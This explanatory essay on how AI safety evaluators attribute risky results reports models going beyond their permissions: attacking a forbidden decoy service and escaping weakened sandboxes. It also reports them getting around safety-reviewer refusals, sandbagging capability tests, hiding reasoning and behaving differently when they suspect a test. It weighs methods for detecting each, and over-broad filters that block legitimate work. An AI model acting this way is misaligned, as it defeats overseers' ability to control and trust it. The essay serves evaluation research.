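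Changing one factor at a time can also mislead when factors interact. In a hypothetical example, a model attacks outsiders in 12% of runs when its task is impossible and the rules are unclear, but never otherwise. Either fixing the task or clarifying the rules would stop the attacks, so an evaluator who tried only one would attribute the whole problem to that factor. Testing all four combinations avoids this mistake but takes many runs. An evaluator would need about 360 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%.

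An evaluator can separate a model's ability to carry out an attack from its tendency to do so unsanctioned by running the same attack with and without permission. If the model breaks into a target in 80% of runs when it is allowed to, and leaves the same target alone when it isn't, it has the capability and is holding back. If it fails to break in even with permission, leaving the target alone without permission is much weaker evidence of restraint.

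### Decoy targets and weakened sandboxes

OpenAI applied some of this reasoning in its decoy-target test. In the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of them impossible, it planted a second flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Getting this flag was about as hard as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems, so a model that failed at its assigned task could try an easier but forbidden target.

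When OpenAI first described the test, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards had gone after the decoy in 56% of runs, while Astra never had. The company later reported 55.4% for Sol at the highest reasoning effort. The high rate fits what METR (2026) had already found, that Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same agent software. OpenAI compared the two models on several related tests as well:

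| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy target | A substantial attack on the planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Planted message board | Following improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Retrying or getting around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Workplace warnings | Working around an access restriction or warning | 64% | 19% |

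Lack of skill can't explain Astra's zero on the decoy target. Astra is far better than Sol at cyberattacks, good enough for OpenAI to classify it as Critical, so it should easily have been able to attack a target that Sol could seriously attack. This makes the decoy result fairly clean evidence about propensity.

The observed attack rate of zero still has a margin of error. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs on this test, which implies at least 400 runs. If the attack rate comes from the same runs and those runs were independent, Astra's true attack rate is unlikely to be above about 0.75%.

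A more important limit is that the test covers only two planted services in one kind of challenge. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. The workplace warnings test, which OpenAI created after Astra's training had finished, is probably a better guide to how well that training generalised. Astra did much better than Sol there, but it still ignored nearly a fifth of the restrictions. The stakes in that test were mostly low, so Astra may be more careful when an action is plainly an attack, although AISI's 12% suggests that it isn't always careful in such cases.

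Anthropic's test makes the forbidden route easier by placing a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model faces more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it can solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%. The rate was 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is too large for chance to explain.

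The high figure for Mythos 5 also helps interpret the AISI incident, where flawed prompts and shared leftovers from AISI's agents had spoiled the comparison between models. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the trouble in that incident. It also had the highest rate of the five Claude models in another test, which had different faults and none of those leftovers. This makes it more likely that the model itself contributed to AISI's result, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 was worse than Sol, which Anthropic's published comparison leaves out.

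Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen a similar lapse, in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

### Could the models have recognised the tests?

The newer models may have behaved better because they realised their restraint was being tested. Mythos 5.2 had the lowest rate of escape, but it and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

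If Astra were no better than Sol, it would attack the decoy in 55% of runs, except when it recognised the test. For its overall rate to be below 0.75%, it would have to recognise the test in nearly 99% of runs. By the same reasoning, if Mythos 5.2 were no better than Mythos 5, it would have to recognise the weakened sandbox about 92% of the time. Both figures are much higher than the rates at which Apollo saw Astra mention a test, although Apollo used different scenarios.

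However, models can recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. So although the calculation makes it unlikely that test recognition explains the whole improvement, recognition could easily explain part of it.

OpenAI has some evidence from more ordinary work, 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It had both models continue each task from the same point while another model simulated the results of their actions. Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra also voiced awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model voiced this awareness, Astra received 57% fewer flags than Sol. The gap should have shrunk if voiced awareness had been producing the improvement.

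This is the best published evidence against recognition as the main explanation, but it too would miss suspicion that the model doesn't express. It also shows a much smaller improvement. Astra had about half as many serious flags as Sol in work resembling real use, rather than none, and it received more flags for searching for credentials.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 published its malicious package because it had decided it was in a simulation. Sol sometimes reasoned that the decoy might be a trap, yet it attacked in about half its runs. AISI notes that Astra often suspected its environment was simulated, and that the 12% would be much weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacked only when that suspicion was correct. Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't separate cases where it believes nothing is at stake from cases where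 it believes evaluators are checking its restraint.

Evaluators could separate the possible explanations for a model's behaviour by running the decoy test at several levels of realism and recording what the model believes about its situation, including whether it suspects a test. If attacks become more common as the scenario becomes more convincing, the model was probably behaving well in the less convincing versions because it suspected a test. If attacks become rarer, some of the misbehaviour in earlier tests came from a belief that nothing was real. An unchanged attack rate would be the most reassuring result for a model like Astra, provided that the most realistic version convinced it.

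## Looking for capabilities a model does not show

Sandbagging is harder to trace than an attack on a decoy because the only evidence it leaves is mediocre work, which plenty of harmless models also produce. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether a model that gets 45% on a virology test knows little virology or is holding something back.

A model's pattern of answers occasionally reveals that it is hiding what it knows. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a method from forensic neuropsychology to detect this. Someone who can't answer multiple-choice questions will score about as well as chance, so someone who scores much worse must know the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers on average, and 12 or fewer only about one time in a thousand. A model that scored 12 would almost certainly know many of the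 answers, unless the answer key was wrong.

A sandbagging model can easily defeat the method by aiming for the chance score of 25%, or for the score of an ordinary weaker model. When told to underperform, the small models in the paper favoured options in particular positions rather than avoiding the right answers. This would normally leave a score near chance.

Other patterns give a vaguer warning. When a model fails easy questions but passes harder ones, the evaluator still doesn't know how much better the model could do, or whether it is also underperforming in a subject where its scores look normal. The underlying difficulty, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), is that sandbagging is measured relative to what a model can really do, which may be unknown.

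### A game with a known answer

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, got around this difficulty by deliberately making some of the test models sandbag. AISI ran the exercise with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign. A hidden password restored the sandbaggers' full performance, so the red team could show that they had the ability.

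A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In a second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase, with training |
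|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers, Oak, but wrongly accused all three benign models. Its report recommended the other sandbagger, Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, the team caught Cedar but cleared Oak, and it still accused two benign models. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas calling every model benign would have been correct for three. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because winning required it to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and 50% or less for a benign model.

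The Oak results show the difference between detection and attribution. In the first phase, the team correctly concluded that Oak was sandbagging. But it assigned a 92% probability to sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, where Oak was not sandbagging, and only 75% on the hacking challenges, where it was. A developer who acted on the more confident answer would have looked for the wrong capability.

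Yew was a copy of a small, ordinary model, padded to look larger. The blue team had the original as a trusted reference, but the team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better, so it found ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. Evaluators of a new frontier model could easily make the same error, because they also expect it to outperform its predecessors.

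The team did better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, catching one of two sandbaggers and making no false accusations. Some of the caught sandbagger's mistakes were obviously intentional, and the benign models had no misleading odd habits. In the final game, Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, and automated tools for reading transcripts often flagged the benign models as suspicious.

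### Disturbing the model's internals

Adding random noise to the numbers that a model learned in training should make an honest model worse. If a model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever holds its performance down before it damages the underlying skill, so the score can rise. Researchers summarise this with an improvement ratio:

*ξ* = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

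A model that scores 40% normally and 50% at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.25.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested models that had been told to underperform. In 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, a single injection of noise improved performance by more than the largest improvement seen in the same model without that instruction.

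The effect was much weaker in AISI's planted models. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method after the game, the average ratio was 1.094 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tests where it performed well. Models that were only told to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2. The planted models' ratios also varied widely. If they were roughly normally distributed, a sandbagged test would have a higher ratio than a test where the model performed well only about two times in three.

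Taking the best result from several noise levels also pushes the ratio above 1 even when nothing is hidden. Suppose the noise has no effect on a model that scores 40%, and each score has an independent error of 5 points. The best of five scores will be about 6 points too high on average, giving a ratio of about 1.15.

So a high ratio is at most a warning about one test. It can point an evaluator to the hacking challenges rather than the biology questions, but it doesn't show how much ability is missing or whether the model was hiding it. The evaluators may have used a poor prompt instead.

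### Classifiers that read internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. Most probes calculate a weighted sum, *s* = *w* · *a* + *b*, where *a* is the list of activations and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from labelled examples. To get these examples, AISI's blue team told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement from an existing dataset, and recorded the activations. A high *s* on a capability test suggests that the model's internal state resembles the dishonest examples.

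In the first phase of the game, the probes were right about Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The scores were also higher without the password than with it, although the blue team couldn't check this at the time. The team set aside these scores, the best evidence of the phase, because it couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting.

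The doubts were reasonable. Baobab overused double negatives, which set off its deception probe even when it was not being deceptive. Maple looked suspicious when compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger one. The probes failed altogether on Oak. Even Cedar gave a strange result at tic-tac-toe: its probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it deliberately played badly.

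After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. These probes responded to Cedar on the hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe, but not on the reasoning tasks, where it was also sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

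A probe of this kind gives a warning about the model's state, but its score does not indicate a specific hazard, such as viruses or software flaws. Evaluators can narrow down what the warning concerns by comparing scores across tests, as long as the difference comes from deception and not from the wording of the questions.

### Training the lost performance back

The blue team's best method was to train a model on one worked solution to a task and see how far its score rose on the rest of the test. The training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team had no time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges during the game, but in a later analysis, it raised the score by about 35 percentage points.

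Unlike noise or a probe, this method identifies a specific capability, because evaluators can count the hacking challenges that the model used to fail and solves after training. But the rise in score can overstate how much the model was withholding. The password raised Oak's score by 13 points, which is how much the model had been withholding, while training raised it by nearly three times as much.

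Benign models also improved after a little training. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. Tic-tac-toe scores rose to nearly 100% in most cases, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the example. A higher score therefore shows what a model can do after training, but not whether it had been concealing the ability, had never been asked properly or had just learned it.

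The cause often doesn't matter for a decision about a threshold. If one example is enough to turn a model into a competent hacker, someone who stole the model could supply one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this sort of training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it. The cause still matters for the rest of the evaluation, because a model that deliberately failed one test may have done the same on others that nobody thought to retrain it for.

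Training on related tasks is a poor substitute for training on the suspected task itself. Training Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, on one worked science answer raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. Training Oak on reasoning or ordinary programming didn't raise its score on those challenges, which is why the blue team cleared it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover any performance from either sandbagger. The method can therefore confirm only capabilities that the evaluator already suspects.

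It also needs a correct solution to learn from. Developers can supply one for a hacking challenge, but in biology the solution might itself be dangerous, and open-ended research has no agreed answer to copy. Developers could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, but this doesn't work if the model never makes one.

### What each kind of access contributes

AISI's game suggests that evaluators need to examine or train a model to find what it hides. The largest recent set of blind audits, reported in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict this. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses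 at the end, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it uses | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the first words of the model's answer | Outputs | 51.6% |
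| Records from Petri, an automated auditor | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only a model's outputs. Tools that read or alter a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and slightly reduced it on the hardest ones. Steering for honesty did particularly badly because it often produced false confessions, which the auditor then followed up.

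The two results are compatible because the auditors were looking for different things. More varied prompts help auditors find a model that flatters people, since it will flatter an auditor who creates the right situation. The sign of sandbagging is a failure to do something, and failures look much the same whatever causes them. Results from *AuditBench* are therefore a better guide to finding hidden propensities than to finding hidden capabilities.

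Even there, finding evidence was easier than identifying the behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. A tool for inspecting the model's internals showed activity related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditor read a direct description of this behaviour but mistook it for sycophancy.

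The scoring is also generous, because an auditor that succeeds with ten guesses may have made nine wrong ones, and a developer wouldn't know which to believe. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the 58% doesn't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. The same caution applies to an earlier game by Marks and colleagues in 2025, which had no benign decoys like AISI's. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams in that game found a model's hidden aim of exploiting the way it was graded.

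Narrow behaviours are the hardest to find from outputs. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served. *AI Integrity* (2026), on deliberate tampering with models, concludes that testing outputs alone is not enough for national security and recommends combining access to internals with audits of the training data. This is sensible because a record of suspicious training data could supply the hypothesis those auditors lacked. But AISI's blue team wasn't allowed to see the training data and the *AuditBench* tools didn't include it, so neither exercise measured how much the data helps.

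### From planted cases to real ones

Researchers planted the behaviour in all these models, and concealment that arises in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find. Because the planted changes are narrow, they may leave clearer traces inside the model than a tendency that develops gradually. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on the method of planting, with averages ranging from 51.3% on one group of models to 22.2% on another group with the same 14 behaviours. The best tool worked especially well on models whose training text had the same format as the tool's prompts, and evaluators can't assume that a real model's training text will match in this way.

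AISI's planted models may also have been unusually easy to restore by training, since a model with its own reasons to hide an ability might resist. But they were unusually hard to catch, because they had learned when to underperform and didn't need to reason about it. A model that has to decide for itself may do so in writing. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models' written reasoning almost always reflected their choice to underperform. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning from a normal run, the models answered correctly again, so the written reasoning was part of the cause. This is encouraging, but catching underperformance this way depends on models continuing to reason openly, and OpenAI has already found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

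The false alarms probably carry over to real models better than the detection rates do. Yew and the trusted reference were essentially ordinary models, yet the blue team found one of them suspicious and saw the other improve with training. An evaluator of a real model should expect at least as much trouble with false alarms.

Some evidence also comes from a model that nobody had trained to sandbag. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet came across a note about the consequences of its score on a multiplication test. The model got 99% right when the note said it would lose its mathematical ability if it scored below 50%, and 34% when the note said it would lose that ability if it scored above 50%.

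Only the incentive changed, so this is strong evidence that the model was responding to it. The comparison also identifies the withheld ability, because the model demonstrates it in the favourable condition. However, the model is old, and a 65-point drop is easy to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75%, an evaluator would need about 1,100 questions in each condition. The comparison also fails if the model treats both notes as unreliable and underperforms in both conditions.

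### Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities

If evaluators can't reliably catch a model that hides its abilities, a developer can try to show that its models aren't good enough at hiding. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report takes this approach. The report's first claim about misalignment is that Anthropic's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. The claim covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as of 15 July.

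Much of the report's case on misalignment depends on this claim. Anthropic has looked for severe misbehaviour and not found it, and it treats this as evidence that there is none to find. How much the evidence is worth depends on the chance *d* that the search would succeed if something were there. If *p* is the probability of a hidden problem before the search, the probability after finding nothing is:

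*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the probability that a model has a hidden capability starts at 10%, a figure invented for illustration, and a search that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1%. If the search would succeed only 22% of the time, the average for audits of the hardest *AuditBench* models, the probability falls only to 8%. Strong covert capabilities would lower *d*, so Anthropic has to rule them out before its other evidence can be very informative.

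In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined whether Mythos Preview could reason in ways that observers can't follow, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. A model that was poor at all three would struggle to deceive its developer for long. The August report adds that earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe and widespread misalignment. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model to misbehave broadly, the results were obvious.

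The last experiment is reassuring about crude misbehaviour, but Cedar shows that planted problems are not always easy to see. The report's argument is also weakest on sandbagging, which Anthropic acknowledges is inherently hard to detect. The company argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to try several times, often where monitors could see it, but it excludes widespread low-effort sandbagging from this argument because it considers sandbagging unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. That may be true, but sandbagging in a dangerous-capability evaluation does harm indirectly, because a low biology score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability if it underperformed on purpose.

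Anthropic also says that it hadn't reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the report, and that the Hugging Face break-in had made it less confident that severe misalignment would arise only through deliberate training. Its risk ratings have also risen. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February, called the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. In April Anthropic rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and in August it raised its rating for misalignment to low, The Next Web reports.

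According to the February report, Anthropic had committed to writing such documents partly to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what its models could do. The August argument depends on a similar assessment. The argument is also partly circular, because a model that could sandbag well could sandbag on the tests of secrecy and careful action.

The conclusion is still plausible for the models it covers. Those models left long records of their misbehaviour in their reasoning and messages, and a model good at concealment would probably have left fewer. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues that alignment assessments aren't yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Its author is unsure whether the same methods would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

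Anthropic could make the argument less circular by borrowing from AISI's game. It could train a copy of a model on examples of successful concealment, then check whether its monitors still caught the copy. If they did, poor results on the original secrecy tests would be much harder to explain as sandbagging. But the copy would itself be dangerous, and publishing the details could help bad actors. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) similarly warns that an auditor could use its findings to recover withheld abilities, but a bad actor could use them to train sandbagging that resists recovery.

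## Wording the verdict and choosing safeguards

Evaluators are seldom certain whether a model has a hidden ability or why it scored high. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, choose its safeguards and tell the public what the tests found. Most readers can't repeat the tests, so they depend heavily on how the developer words the verdict.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI evaluations as scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Her example is a treatment that seems to suppress production of a protein, because treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. The measurement is sound, but the conclusion that production fell goes beyond it. A developer makes the same mistake if it reports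 a rise in virology scores as a new ability to help with bioweapons.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | A result outside a range set beforehand, and too large for chance to explain easily | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which beat both of AISI's trend lines |
| Cannot be ruled out | A serious rule-out test that the model passed | Gemini 4 Argon, which may have been approaching three capability levels |
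| Treated as reached | The same evidence, plus a decision to apply the stronger safeguards | Claude Opus 4 in biology |
| Reached | A pass on a rule-in test that matches the threshold's definition, once evaluators have excluded faults in the test | GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity |
| Uplift shown | A controlled comparison between people with the model and people with their existing tools | The study of virus-recovery protocols, though only for writing them |

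The verdict "cannot be ruled out" is easy to misuse because it is true of any untested model. It is informative only if evaluators ran a test that could have ruled the capability out. A developer that has not run such a test should say so.

"Treated as reached" describes the developer's decision, and the evidence behind it may be no stronger than the evidence for "cannot be ruled out". A journalist who shortens it to "reached" is claiming evidence that doesn't exist.

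A developer can conclude that a model has reached some thresholds without an uplift study, as with Astra in cybersecurity. But biology thresholds usually describe help given to people, so a developer can hardly claim that a model has reached one without some evidence of uplift.

Published wording often leaves unclear what kind of evidence supports it. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. That could mean that people did better with the model than without it, or that experts inferred from its test results that they would. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, developers usually don't explain why their models' test results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

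### Precautionary classification since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as needing ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could give the level of help with weapons that calls for them. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in that area.

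Later evidence has not settled the biology decisions, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to do so. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It still considers Anthropic's ASL-3 decision largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and were too limited to show much more. The two conclusions are consistent, since a precautionary label means only that the danger is plausible.

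In cybersecurity the later evidence is stronger, but it concerns a different model. Within seven months of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra could build working exploits for unknown flaws. This supports the decision to prepare early, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, because the decisive skills may have first appeared in a later model.

OpenAI could find out more by running the older model on newer tests, such as ones based on the browser flaws that became public in the summer of 2026. A developer has little commercial reason to classify a model it has already replaced, but the result would help show whether OpenAI's precautionary decisions tend to come too early, too late or at about the right time.

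### Acting before the cause is clear

Settling an attribution can take longer than a model's useful life. Hong and colleagues published their trial nine months after the release of Opus 4, and Anthropic had already replaced the model by then. A developer can relax an unnecessary filter within weeks, but if it leaves out a necessary safeguard, it can't undo a resulting attack or recall a model it has released for public download.

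A mistaken precaution mostly harms people doing legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra will prevent some businesses and agencies from repairing their own systems. The limits are meant to stop attackers, but they will leave those systems easier to attack.

Precautionary labels are also not self-correcting. If a developer restricts a model and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. If the developer keeps applying the label to each new model, the label will eventually no longer distinguish one model from another.

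On balance, the case for acting early is stronger, at least for hazards that could kill thousands of people. But the objections are good reasons to give the label a review date and to name the test that would remove it. Otherwise, a judgement made under uncertainty can easily become permanent.

### Safeguards that don't need a named hazard

A developer that can't yet identify the hazard can begin with isolation and monitoring. Isolation limits what a model can reach, so it reduces the damage from an escape whether the model was cheating on a test, misunderstanding its instructions or deliberately attacking someone. Monitoring can stop an unauthorised action before anyone knows why the model attempted it.

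Both companies strengthened these controls after the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes to its containment and monitoring systems. Ryan adds that the company paused many evaluations that gave models internet access and began monitoring web-search tests that still needed that access in real time.

According to Axios, OpenAI believes from retrospective testing that its ordinary production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They were off as part of the test procedure. If OpenAI is right, these safeguards would have stopped the attack about six weeks before outside investigators published an explanation of the agents' motive.

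General safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the company's programming tool, users may have to review the flagged action before the task continues. When other software uses the model directly, the task stops.

Isolation also does little to prevent misuse after release, because someone who wants advice on growing a virus needs only the text of the answer. To prevent such misuse, the developer needs a filter and has to decide which answers it should block.

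### What a broad filter costs

Anthropic's biology filter for Fable is a separate, smaller AI system that checks both requests and answers. It is meant to catch clearly harmful content, dual-use research and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very likely harmless. Some margin is hard to avoid because, for example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against.

At launch the margin covered almost all of biology. Constantin reports that harmless requests triggered the filter and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic accepted this because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter, which cut biology blocks by 85% in August 2026.

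In November, Fable 5.2 reduced blocks by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports reductions of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If nearly all blocks fell into these two subjects, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). If Fable 5.1 blocked biology as often as the updated Fable 5 did, biology blocks have fallen to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60). Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If that is true, most of the blocks it removed added very little safety.

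Some of the improvement comes from changing the rules instead of applying them more accurately. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports an earlier 60% reduction in mistaken cyber blocks, partly because users may now look for software flaws with the model, though they still may not develop exploits. To draw that line, the company has to know which step of an attack it is worried about. Better attribution therefore allows a narrower filter that blocks less ordinary work.

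Broad filters also make it harder for outsiders to check the attribution. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that runs independent benchmarks, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, was not publicly available, so testers without special access couldn't establish whether Fable had the capabilities that were supposed to justify the filter.

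### Comparing the costs

In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous biological capability. If the model has the capability and the developer does nothing, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack within three months that would cause $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is therefore $500 million if the capability is real, and $50 million given the developer's 10% estimate.

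A broad filter would prevent 95% of the expected damage but wrongly block 10 million requests, at a cost of $2 each. A narrow filter would wrongly block 85% fewer requests but prevent only 80% of the damage. Monitoring would cost $8 million and prevent half the damage, whatever the hazard. The table shows the cost of each safeguard plus the damage that remains, in millions of dollars.

| Safeguard | 1% chance of a real hazard | 10% chance | 50% chance |
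|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Narrow filter | 4 | 13 | 53 |
| Broad filter | 20 | 23 | 33 |
| Narrow filter aimed at the wrong hazard | 8 | 53 | 253 |
| Monitoring | 11 | 33 | 133 |

The narrow filter is the best choice until the chance of a real hazard reaches about 23%, when the broad filter becomes better. But if the real danger is a cyberattack that would do equal damage, the narrow biology filter is worse than doing nothing, because it burdens users without reducing the danger. In the 10% column, the developer must be more than 50% sure that it has named the right hazard for the narrow filter to be better than monitoring.

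These results depend on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which nobody can estimate well. If it were 1 in 10,000, the figures in the 1% column would apply to a 10% chance of a real hazard, and the narrow filter would save only $1 million. A developer can also combine safeguards, and probably should while the attribution is uncertain.

### What a reader needs in order to check an attribution

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Several of its requirements help readers test the rival explanations for a flag.

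| Explanation | Relevant disclosures under STREAM |
|---|---|
| Chance | Number of questions and runs, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Scoring error | How the developer created the grading criteria, and whether it compared an automatic grader with human or other graders |
| Change in refusals | Exact model version, and which safeguards were active |
| Poor elicitation | Elicitation methods, and results under other testing conditions |
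| The named hazard | The threat the test relates to, any results that would rule the capability in or out, and a human baseline or another comparison |
| General improvement | No specific item |

Because of the gap in the last row, a developer could meet every requirement and still leave readers unable to tell whether a biology score rose faster than the model's general ability. Adding results from a matched control task would help.

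Small undocumented changes to a test can also make its scores hard to compare. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model. The change made the test more realistic, but it also meant that the new score was not directly comparable with older multiple-choice scores.

STREAM also recommends that developers state what evidence would falsify their conclusions, whether they committed to this in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there was notable disagreement. Stating what would falsify the conclusion would answer the complaint that Anthropic named no score that would have put Mythos 5.2 in CB-2.

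The standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer can meet it with a thorough report of a poor test. Some details also remain too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report.

This makes the third party's own conduct important. SecureBio's full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. SecureBio was reviewing its own work, so this is weaker evidence of compliance than an outside review would be. SecureBio also disclosed when it had access and which configurations it tested, and said that OpenAI had suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but had not controlled the methods. These details help readers judge what the assessors could have found.

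Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Deeper access lets evaluators check more, but they may still be unable to publish what they find, as METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic's research showed. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports continuing questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

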